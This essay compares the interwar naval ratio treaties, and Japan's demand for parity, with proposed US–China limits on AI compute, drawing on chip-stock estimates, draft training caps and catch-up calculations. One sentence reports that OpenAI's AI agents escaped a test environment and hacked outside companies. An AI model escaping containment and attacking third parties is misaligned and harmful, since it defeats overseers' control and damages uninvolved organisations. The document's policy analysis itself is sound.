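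The British offer was not quite a fair test of what Japan wanted. The British did not tell the Americans about the sloping line, and both they and the Japanese knew that Washington would reject any rise in Japan's ratio, even after 1942. The Japanese delegates could use that as an excuse for their own lack of enthusiasm. Even so, a cabinet that wanted equal status without the expense of an equal fleet would have found much to like in the offer, and would at least have told its delegates to explore it.

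The tentative schedule for 1937 to 1942 had Japan building about 250,000 tons, not counting carriers. That was within its means and less than half of what it planned to build in 1937 and 1939. But a programme that each government could revise when it liked would not have survived the war with China that began in July 1937. It might have given the other navies earlier warning of what Japan was building, if Japan had declared its ships honestly.

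### Grievance or pretext

If the Japanese navy made its demand only to have it refused, accepting it would have achieved nothing. The evidence critics mention most is that Japan named no figure for the limit, but this is rather weak, since a government can sincerely want others to accept a principle before it discusses figures. In Hall's account of the October plan, Britain and the United States were to set the level because they had the largest fleets, which would give Japan an innocent reason for not naming one. That is hard to reconcile with Japan's insistence on a low limit, but the inconsistency looks more like an unfinished policy than a trick.

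The delegates' instructions are more informative. Yamamoto had no authority to bargain over the British alternatives in 1934, and Nagano had orders in January 1936 to make no concession. Roosevelt had given Davis several fallback positions, but all of them kept the ratio, so the Americans were equally unwilling to compromise on it. The Japanese instructions show that Tokyo would not settle for less than equality, but they do not show that it wanted its demand to be refused.

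Internal navy papers suggest that officers believed in the demand for equality, and also that they wanted to be rid of the treaty whatever replaced it. In Hall's summary, a petition of June 1934, signed by every officer of captain's rank or above, asked the navy minister and Prince Fushimi to end the Washington treaty and establish "equality and independence of action". The signatories claimed to fear that younger officers might otherwise act hastily. They would not have needed to petition their own minister if the demand were only a pretext to impress foreigners.

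Hirota's private remark that Japan had to terminate the treaties however far the other powers went is the strongest evidence that the demand was a pretext, since he was the minister with most to gain from an agreement. But he may have meant only that, even if every power accepted a common limit, Japan would need to replace a treaty whose main provision was the ratio. The American naval attaché reported on the day of Hirota's remark that the Japanese would sign a new treaty "provided Japan's just claims are recognised". Sir Robert Clive, the British ambassador, was less hopeful. After sounding out Hirota that autumn, he concluded that Hirota would be happy to see naval limitation end, and wanted an agreement with Britain only after the talks had failed.

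The design work on the *Yamato* shows that the navy was preparing to build without treaty limits in the same month that Yamamoto was proposing to abolish battleships. But designs cost little, and any prudent navy would have made some. Ships under construction are better evidence because they commit money. Hall notes that Japan's building programmes of 1931 and 1934 included many ships due for completion in 1937, just after the limits were to end. The limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines would have expired then anyway, so those ships do not prove that the navy had already decided to denounce the Washington treaty. They do suggest that it did not intend to let a successor treaty hold it to the old totals.

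The evidence fits a Japanese navy that believed in its demand but was content to see it fail. Such a navy would probably have signed a treaty with a low common limit, which would have reduced the American fleet to the size of its own without Japan giving anything in return. But it preferred freedom from treaty limits to any terms Britain and the United States were likely to offer. Whether it would have signed could be tested only if one of those governments accepted the principle and proposed a figure, and neither did.

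### Whether the ratio had protected Japan

The building race after 1936 seems to prove the Treaty Faction right that the ratio had restrained the United States more than Japan, since Japanese planners came to expect that their navy would have 30 percent of American strength by 1944. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that Japan gained important strategic benefits from arms control, although its naval leaders did not think so. According to Dingman's summary, a seven-volume Japanese history of the road to the Pacific war, published in the early 1960s, also implied that Japan had prospered and grown in relative strength while the limits lasted.

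Andrade disagrees about the 1920s. He thinks that Congress, the public and most presidents were so unwilling to pay for warships that the navy would probably never have finished its 1916 programme, with or without a treaty. Even if it had, Japanese building would probably have given Japan well over 60 percent of American battleship strength. President Harding had sounded fiercer in 1921, saying that if the other powers would not agree, "then we'll say 'God damn you, it's a race!'" But Congress controlled the money, and for most of the next twelve years it would not fund even the ships the treaties permitted.

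Hall points out that the British and American governments stayed below their treaty limits partly because they expected the next conference to lower them, and saw little point in building ships they might soon have to scrap. The process of limitation thus held American building down further than the ratio required. Meanwhile, Japan kept its fleet at treaty strength, and Hall finds that the treaties hardly restrained it after the first cuts in battleships. Some of its heavy cruisers reportedly displaced 3,000 tons more than the 10,000 it declared.

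The ratio gave Japan modest protection in the 1920s, when the Americans did not want to build warships. It would have protected Japan much more from 1934, when they did, but Japan gave notice that year that it was withdrawing from the treaty.

Prime Minister Hamaguchi had made the same argument in 1930, when he told his opponents that failure in London would start a naval race that Japan could not win. He prevailed because he was willing to overrule the naval staff and had the support of the court, with Emperor Hirohito directing him to make "every effort" to conclude a treaty. By 1934 Ōsumi had retired most of the admirals who could have repeated the argument with authority, and Okada could not easily overrule those who remained.

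The argument had also become less convincing to anyone who judged by recent experience, because the Americans had been able to outbuild Japan for more than a decade and had not done so. Government spending had meanwhile helped the Japanese economy recover quickly from the depression, so warships no longer looked like a pure burden on the country. And because the treaties limited the navy but not the army, a naval officer could see restraint as losing money to the soldiers in Manchuria.

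Naval doctrine also favored leaving the treaties. Dingman thinks Japan's naval leaders focused too narrowly on one decisive battle and the ratio they would need to win it. Officers who expected that battle to decide the war cared much more about the ships each side would have on the day than about what American yards could launch two years later. By that standard, leaving the treaties worked for a while, since at the end of 1941 Japan had the 70 percent ratio it had wanted since before the First World War.

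The Treaty Faction's case was also awkward to make in public. Its supporters had to tell voters that Japan was safer as the third naval power because it was too poor to compete for second place. Nationalists had killed two prime ministers since 1930, and the captains' petition had just warned of what the younger officers might do.

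## What equal ceilings would mean for American and Chinese compute, 2023–2026

When Japan asked for equality in 1934, the treaties allowed it nearly two-thirds of the American tonnage. China is much further behind in compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) used to train and run AI systems. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that about 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. With a gap of about seven to one, an equal limit could require the United States to give up most of its chips or none of them, depending on what it covered and how high it was set.

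### Who has the chips

Epoch AI, a research group, based its October estimate on customs records and included the chips China makes itself. That estimate counts chips by location, which is not always the owner's country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the compute in leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent. The American lead by ownership is therefore at least fourteen to one.

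Smuggling probably explains much of the difference, because the ownership count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so Epoch AI's median is roughly 4 percent of it. Adding that 4 percent to the 5 percent brings China's share close to the customs estimate.

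The true figure could be higher. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in December that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. They point to large mismatches in trade statistics, though their firm sells data on the subject. None of these counts includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

An older estimate shows a smaller gap, of five to one. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers and China had 15 percent, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The dataset covers only large machines, so the difference between the estimates does not prove that China has since fallen further behind, but Epoch AI also found that the Chinese share by ownership had decreased over time.

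American export controls prevent China from legally obtaining the most powerful chips and much of the foreign memory needed to make rival chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Since 19 November 2026 the controls have also required licences for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

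### The gap between the best models

China is much closer in the quality of its AI models. *US vs China*, an online dashboard, cites Stanford's 2026 index for a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the top American and Chinese models in March 2026, down from at least 17.5 points in early 2023. The scores come from Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers.

By November, observers expected the gap to widen. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, described the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gave a figure of up to nine months. These figures are best read as forecasts of the effect of new American restrictions, and they cannot be converted into points on a leaderboard.

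The United States has had a sevenfold lead over China in chips, but so far its lead in models has been only months. Parekh attributes the small gap to smuggled chips, rented chips and the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones, all of which the American government and companies were trying to stop. Another reason is that no country uses all its chips to train one model. Many run existing models for customers, so a country with far fewer chips can still assemble enough for a large training run.

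### What the draft agreements would limit

The best-known draft compute caps would limit the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, in each training run. That number depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run.

An early example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would have banned AI systems that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and required governments to regulate those above 10^21. It would also have banned human-level AI, however much compute it needed. Countries would have had to report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced chips, and to negotiate over an international agency to check the reports. The parties would have reviewed the upper threshold every year, because better algorithms would make dangerous systems possible with less compute.

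In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) kept the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. By their estimates, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The ban would therefore stop developers in either country from training another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing models.

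Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superhuman AI built with current methods would probably destroy humanity. They want a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing council. Since neither government would trust the other's word, most of the plan deals with finding and watching chips:

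- Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, using sales records, power consumption, informants and inspections.
- The coalition would track new chips from the factories, which are few enough to make this practical.
- Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the monitored chips, to check whether they were training new models or running old ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this work.

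The limit of 16 chips would make it slow to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP. If the chips use half their capacity, as Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. About 400 could perform 10^24 in a month. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would otherwise allow more capable models every year within the same compute limit.

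### Equal training runs and unequal stocks

A limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run would apply equally to both countries but leave their stocks of chips as unequal as before. The 1936 naval treaty similarly limited the size of each battleship but not the number each navy could build.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At half its capacity, it could in principle perform 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half hours. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about fourteen times as much compute and could do the same in 15 minutes. Both runs would be within the limit, but Colossus 2 could finish fourteen of them in the time Horinger needs for one.

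The United States could also run many more copies of its existing models. If inspectors could enforce the research restrictions, it couldn't use those copies to invent better training methods, but it could still use them for business, science and much military work. If the agreement collapsed, the United States, with seven times China's chips, could immediately start much larger training runs. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to count that as an American advantage under the treaty.

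The United States would still be making a sacrifice, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of its technological lead among their plan's drawbacks. It could keep its existing models but could no longer use its larger stock of chips to train bigger ones, which is the most direct way to stay ahead. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. China would also give up larger training runs, and with them its chance of overtaking the United States, but it has fewer chips for such runs.

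### Ceilings on national stocks

An agreement could instead cap each country's total stock of chips. Applying Epoch AI's shares to Stanford HAI's world total gives the United States about 12.3 million H100-equivalents and China about 1.7 million. The shares and the total cover slightly different periods, and the stocks have grown since, so the proportions matter more than the exact amounts. The table shows four designs for such a cap, in millions of H100-equivalents.

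| Design | American limit | Chinese limit | American change | Chinese change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio at current shares | 12.3 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal ceiling at the American level | 12.3 | 12.3 | 0 | +10.6 |
| Equal ceiling at the Chinese level | 1.7 | 1.7 | −10.6 | 0 |
| Cut of 20 percent for each country | 9.8 | 1.4 | −2.5 | −0.3 |

A fixed ratio at current shares would not require either country to scrap any chips, but China would have to accept 14 percent of the American level for as long as the agreement lasted. If China were instead allowed the 60 percent that Japan had in battleships, it could own 7.4 million H100-equivalents, more than four times what it has now.

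An equal ceiling at the American level would require the United States only to stop adding chips, while giving China the right to seven times its present stock. If China built up to the ceiling, the two countries' combined compute would rise by about 76 percent, so the agreement would do little for people who want a cap because they think there is already too much compute. China could not build up that quickly under current export controls, so its equality would be mostly nominal unless the agreement lifted them, which would sharply shorten the American lead.

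If the ceiling were set at China's level, the United States would have to give up 86 percent of its chips. Replacing 10.6 million H100s at 2025 prices would cost roughly $330 billion, though newer chips provide the same compute for less. Private companies own most of these chips, so the American government would have to compensate them or force them to comply. China would keep all its chips but give up the right to increase its total compute.

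If each country cut its stock by 20 percent, the United States would remove about seven chips for every one that China removed, but it would still have seven times as many afterwards. Proportional cuts and an equal ceiling differ more when the cuts are deep. An equal ceiling at the Chinese level would leave each country with 1.7 million chips, about 3.4 million combined. To reach the same total through proportional cuts, each would have to give up 76 percent of its stock, leaving the United States with 3.0 million and China with 0.4 million.

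All four designs depend on knowing how many chips China has, which is hard because estimates of the number smuggled range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That spread is about three-quarters the size of the whole Chinese stock in the table. China would also have reasons to misreport. It would gain by declaring too many chips under a fixed ratio based on current stocks, but too few under a ceiling set at its own level, because the United States would then have to cut its stock further while China kept the hidden chips. By declaring the smuggled chips, China would also reveal to Washington how many had escaped its controls.

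The parties would also have to decide which chips count toward each country's ceiling. An American company's data centre in Malaysia would count toward the American total if chips were counted by ownership, but not if they were counted by location. Neither method would count chips that a Chinese company rents abroad toward China's total. The November export rule is based on where the customer has its headquarters. A treaty could do the same, but inspectors would then need to know who was using each data centre as well as who owned it.

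### How long a frozen leader would stay ahead

If the United States stopped at its present level and China kept building, the time China needed to catch up would depend on the size of the gap and on how fast its own stock grew. Suppose China's stock multiplies by g every year. After t years it is g^t times as large, and it equals the American stock when g^t equals the gap. The catch-up time in years is therefore

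t = ln(gap) / ln(g).

With a fivefold gap and growth of 2.5-fold a year, the time is ln(5) / ln(2.5), or about 1.8 years. The table gives the time in years for other gaps and growth rates.

| Gap at the start | 1.5-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 (supercomputers, March 2025) | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 7.2 to 1 (location, October 2026) | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 14 to 1 (ownership, end of 2025) | 6.5 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

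The size of the gap matters less than the growth rate. At 2.5-fold annual growth, doubling the gap extends the lead by only nine months. China's growth rate is uncertain, because the two faster rates in the table are for the whole world, where American companies did most of the buying. The compute of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI.

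China's compute could well grow more slowly while the export controls last. Epoch AI expects the Horinger site to grow from 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026 to 141,000 in early 2028, a little under 1.5-fold a year. One site is weak evidence for a whole country, and Horinger had grown more than fourfold in the previous 14 months. But a shortage of memory affects all of Huawei's production. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

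On these figures, the United States would stay ahead for about two years after freezing its compute if China's grew at the world rate, and for about five if the controls held China to 1.5-fold growth. That difference gives American negotiators a strong reason to keep the controls under any equal ceiling, and Chinese negotiators an equally strong reason to demand their removal before signing.

Without a freeze, China might never catch up. If the American stock also multiplies by h every year, China catches up in ln(gap) / (ln(g) − ln(h)) years, and only if its own annual multiplier, g, is larger than h. With China's stock growing 2.5-fold a year and the American stock doubling, a gap of 7.2 to 1 would take almost nine years to close. An end to American growth might therefore be worth more to China than any particular ratio in an agreement on total stocks.

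### What officials and companies have said

Miotti worked at Conjecture, an AI company, so both drafts came from outside government. American policy has so far limited China's chips but not America's. The statement issued with the November export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), calls the United States "the global leader in advanced computing". The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, says its mission includes continued American leadership in strategic technology.

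Washington has been less consistent about how large the lead should be. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, and a rule followed in January. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates about as fast, so a million of them would have increased the Chinese stock in the table by more than half.

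Chinese leaders have complained about access to AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned an AI conference in Shanghai that the technology could become limited to a few countries and companies, and he proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. A common ceiling at the American level would address that complaint only if China could also get the chips to reach it.

In the United States, the push for limits has come largely from people who build AI. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, was signed by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. They asked the American government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier"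 of automated AI development.

The open letter from frontier lab employees, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, names no compute limit and does not mention equality between countries. It asks for the means to slow down but takes no position on whether to use them now. That vagueness probably helped it gather signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Dean Ball, a signatory at OpenAI, thought a first agreement would need only the United States and China.

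The letter appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then said that the world might have to "pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He wanted time for society to prepare for new capabilities. This argument concerns speed and does not settle how much compute each country should have.

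Anthropic has been more explicit about keeping an advantage over China. Chhabra (2025) testified for the company before a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a paper on how the two countries might stand in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

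Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the open letter. In September he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies admit outside evaluators and that democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought this could give developers time to make their systems safer without sacrificing the American lead.

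*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, set out principles for American legislation, including "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves. Amodei rejected a general halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He supported coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

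Amodei's position is compatible with a limit on training runs or on the pace of progress, since either could leave American companies with most of the chips. It is hard to reconcile with an equal ceiling on national chip stocks. Such a ceiling would remove the American advantage immediately if it were set at the Chinese level, and within a few years if it were set at the American level, unless the export controls held.

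In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed with Amodei that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but objected that Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. Bauschard asked which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. A compute treaty would need at least a rough answer to "by how much", because a nine-month lead in models and a seven-to-one lead in chips call for very different limits.

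## How far the naval case carries over to a compute agreement

People who write about AI agreements have mostly used nuclear treaties as models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of that literature, also lists the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The naval treaties get less attention. Scher and colleagues mention the Washington treaty in a footnote to their draft, because it named the ships each navy had to scrap. The few writers who draw lessons from the treaty disagree about what those lessons are.

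### What others have concluded

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares how eight sets of treaties could end. Finke considers the Washington treaty relevant because it put numerical limits on technology that nobody had yet developed. For a limit on training compute, Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for raising the limit. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave early on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events. Four months is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so a member could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had started building one.

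Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI, and cites "the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty" as a reason. The treaty is an odd example, since it contained such a right and Japan used it. But it gives the recommendation some support, because no party could leave before the end of 1936 and the limits lasted until then. Finke also wrongly places Japan's notice of withdrawal at the end of a "24-year period".

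Japan's behaviour more directly supports another of Finke's worries, that developers who expected a fixed-term agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing, and that interested groups could organise around the expiry date. The Japanese navy ordered the design for *Yamato* more than two years before the limits ended, and the deadline of 31 December 1934 gave the Fleet Faction a date by which it had to win.

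R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from an American think tank, uses Japan's exit as a warning against signing any AI limits with China. It describes how Japan left in 1934 and built freely while its former partners were stuck with navies planned around the treaty. This chronology is wrong, because the limits bound Japan until the end of 1936 and its notice released all five powers on the same day. The American acts of 1938 and 1940 then authorised about three times as much tonnage as Japan's plans of 1937 and 1939. The description fits the 1936 treaty better, since Britain was still building 35,000-ton battleships with 14-inch guns when Japan laid down *Yamato*.

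*The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) applies the naval case to China's nuclear build-up. Maurer and Maurer argue that Japan accepted a lower rank in 1922 because its leaders feared what the United States could build, and that later leaders decided American wealth would not matter if Americans refused to spend it. They conclude that the United States should strengthen its forces to make later agreements possible. Katō Tomosaburō's reasoning in 1921 supports their argument. The events of 1933 and 1934 fit it less well, because the American ships ordered in those years made Japan's demand more urgent.

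### A lower rank and its price

Chris McGuire, who led policy on Chinese AI at the National Security Council under President Biden, proposes a more general rule in *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026). He argues that every past bilateral agreement on strategic arms came either when the two countries were at overall parity or after one had decided that it could not win the competition. The Washington treaty had five parties, so the rule does not cover it, but Japan in 1922 is a good example of the second case. China still believes it can overtake the United States in AI, so McGuire wants Washington to convince it otherwise before negotiating.

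Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also think China will refuse a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States threaten to throttle trade to get China to agree to a deal. In 1921 the American building programme posed a comparable threat to Japan, but Japan also received the freeze on Pacific bases.

Chips would be the obvious compensation to offer China. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests that the United States could sell them while keeping "a fixed, favorable compute advantage", by tying the quality of its exports to that of the chips China makes. This is a proposal for export policy, but a treaty on the same terms would set a ratio and compensate China for accepting it. In one respect, the chips would give China a stronger reason to stay in the treaty than the freeze on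 bases gave Japan. Matsudaira hoped in 1934 to keep the freeze without the ratio, whereas China would need new chips every year and could lose the supply by leaving.

Beijing would also know that Washington could cut off the supply, since American chip policy has already changed direction within a year. So China would have good reason to keep funding its own chip industry regardless of a treaty's terms.

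### Unused allowances

Roosevelt's decision to build up to the treaty limits mattered in Tokyo because the Japanese navy had grown used to a better ratio than the treaties gave it. This would probably not happen under a compute agreement, because American companies are already buying chips very quickly and would be the first to fill any allowance.

Suppose the two countries agreed on a common ceiling of 20 million H100-equivalents. If its stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the United States would go from 12.3 million to the ceiling in about six months. China, starting from 1.7 million, would need 2.7 years at the same rate, or six years at 1.5-fold growth. China would then have the unused allowance, and Washington would be alarmed when China began to build. For China, a closer counterpart to the Vinson–Trammell Act would be a new round of export controls, which could make it stop expecting to close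 the gap.

### Equal status and opponents at home

There is little direct evidence that China wants equal compute as a mark of rank. Premier Li Qiang's complaint in 2025 was about access to AI, and the prediction that China will reject second place comes from Americans. A columnist for Townhall, who met Communist Party advisers and the heads of Chinese AI laboratories, reported a different objection in May 2026. One of them responded to the example of American and Soviet nuclear cooperation by saying, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is a single remark by an unnamed person, but it concerns what happens to the weaker party after it signs, and no wording in a preamble would fix that problem.

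The lack of a demand for parity in compute today is not very reassuring either. Japan went from proposing ratios to demanding parity in little more than a year, after officers who had always disliked the limits took control of its navy.

The groups that might gain from refusing a compute agreement differ from those in the naval case. Huawei would lose customers if a treaty brought American chips into China. American companies own most of the chips that a low ceiling would take away, and even companies that favour slowing down, such as Anthropic, want to keep the American lead over China.

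*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes another way in which domestic opponents could block an agreement. Inspections that reassure one country can expose the other's secrets, while milder inspections leave doubts that opponents can use to demand more access. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven, though neither number was based on seismology. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. The Fleet Faction, by contrast, objected to the limits themselves, so better inspections would not have won it over.

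### Twenty-year ships and five-year chips

The Washington treaty let a navy replace a capital ship twenty years after its completion. Large cloud companies have generally written off their servers over five or six years, and rapid growth shrinks old chips to a small share of the total even sooner. If a country's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the chips it has today will provide about 6 percent of its total in three years.

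A building holiday therefore preserved the fleets of 1922, but a ten-year ban on new chips would leave both countries with largely worn-out machines, so a compute agreement would have to regulate replacements almost from the start. A surprise head start would also matter more than it did in the 1930s, when two years was half the time needed to build a battleship. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a two-year head start would multiply a country's compute about sixfold, a factor nearly as large as the American lead over China. Finke's four months would add 36 percent.

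A compute limit would also become less effective over time. Finke points out that a cap on training compute would not stop progress, because data and algorithms would keep improving. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result each year, a training run of 10^24 operations would, after three years, achieve what takes 8 × 10^24 today, twice what DeepSeek-R1 required. Naval architects also learned to get more from each ton, but a 35,000-ton battleship of 1937 was not worth eight from 1922. The parties to a compute treaty could not leave their main figures unchanged for fourteen years, as the naval powers did.

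R Street argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because the number of parameters in a model (the values it learns in training) is a poor guide to its ability. The draft treaties instead count chips and arithmetic operations, which inspectors can verify, so the objection is too strong. But the same number of chips or operations will produce more capable AI every year.

The Washington treaty benefited from battleships being "easy to define and hard to hide", according to the defence website 19FortyFive. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because of their size and power supply. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers verification relatively tractable for rules on AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. Smaller groups of chips are easier to hide, and estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China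 differ by more than a million.

The Japanese navy could not conceal that it was building battleships, but it did conceal how big they were. A training run, like the size of those ships, is hard to observe from outside. Analysts can find a data centre in satellite photographs and estimate its capacity, but they would need access to the machines or their records to learn whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers.

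### Whether compute has a geography

Davis argued that equal fleets would in practice give Japan superiority in the Pacific, because of distance and scattered possessions. Compute has no real counterpart to distance, because a model trained in Texas works just as well in Singapore.

Serving customers can tie up a country's chips much as overseas commitments tied up a navy's ships, but the chips can be recalled faster. American companies run models for customers all over the world. If each country had 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and American companies used 60 percent of theirs for customers while Chinese companies used 30 percent, the United States would have 0.68 million left for training and China 1.19 million. But a company can move chips from customers' work to training within days, though this would annoy its customers. A British admiral who sent five more battleships to Singapore left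 Europe without them for months.

Cheating is a closer parallel to geography in the naval case, because it could make equal limits favour one side. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American courts would enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own companies ignored it. If they are right, equal limits would leave China with more compute. The size of that advantage would depend on the ceiling. Suppose China hid a million H100-equivalents, which is within the range of the smuggling estimates. It would then have 59 percent more compute than the United States if both countries were capped at China's present level, and 8 percent more if both were capped at the American level. Under a fixed ratio at current shares, it would have only 22 percent of the American total.

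A wide margin therefore protects the leader against undetected cheating, which is a better argument for a ratio than any based on status. It is weaker than Davis's argument in one way, because inspectors could reduce the danger of cheating, whereas Davis relied on the distance between Hawaii and Manila, which negotiation could not change.

Most other lasting conditions favour the United States. Huawei makes so much less compute than Nvidia that if an agreement on equal stocks broke down, the Americans could rebuild their lead much faster than China could build one. But the factories that make Nvidia's best chips are mostly in Taiwan, about a hundred miles from the Chinese coast. To recover from a failed treaty, the United States would therefore depend on an island as hard to defend as the Philippines were in 1934.

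Taiwan aside, an American negotiator could not easily claim that equal compute would give China superiority. A negotiator who objected honestly would say that the United States is ahead and wants to stay ahead.

### Germany, the Soviet Union and nuclear China

The naval case shows that rivals can keep to a ratio for more than a decade, and that the ratio can collapse soon after new leaders take control of one navy. One case is not enough to tell how often either happens, or to separate the effect of the ratio from that of the depression or the invasion of Manchuria. The terms were different in three other cases.

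Britain's agreement with Germany in June 1935 allowed Germany 35 percent of British tonnage, or about 420,000 tons by the treaty figures. That was a much lower share than Japan's, but the Versailles treaty had allowed Germany only six armoured ships and no submarines. The Admiralty expected Germany to take until at least 1942 to reach the new limit. Hitler renounced the agreement on 28 April 1939, after Britain had promised to defend Poland, even though the German fleet was still well below the limit. Generous limits therefore do not by themselves keep a government in a treaty.

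Soviet-American arms limits fared better than the naval ratios. A 1972 agreement froze the two countries' missile launchers at roughly 2,350 Soviet and 1,710 American, which left the United States with 73 percent of the Soviet number. The United States compensated with more bombers and more warheads per missile, but many in Congress still disliked the lower figure, as Japan had disliked its lower naval ratio. In a resolution, Senator Henry Jackson asked that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers each, of which 1,320 could carry missiles with multiple warheads.

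The Vladivostok ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers required little change because the Soviet and American forces were already close in size. In June 1979, when the two countries wrote the ceiling into the SALT II treaty, the Soviet Union had 2,504 and the United States had 2,283. The limit meant that the Soviet Union would have to give up 104, while the United States could add up to 117. The Senate never approved SALT II, but both governments broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

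The table shows how much the leading power would have to give up under a common ceiling set midway between the two sides. The naval figures are treaty tonnages, and the nuclear figures for China come from Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*.

| What the ceiling would limit | Trailing power's share of the leader's total | Leader's cut |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet and American launchers and bombers, 1979 | 91% | 4% |
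| American and Chinese launchers and bombers, latest counts | 75% | 13% |
| American and Japanese tonnage, 1934 | 64% | 18% |
| American and Chinese warheads, latest counts | 16% | 42% |
| American and Chinese AI chips, 2026 | 14% | 43% |

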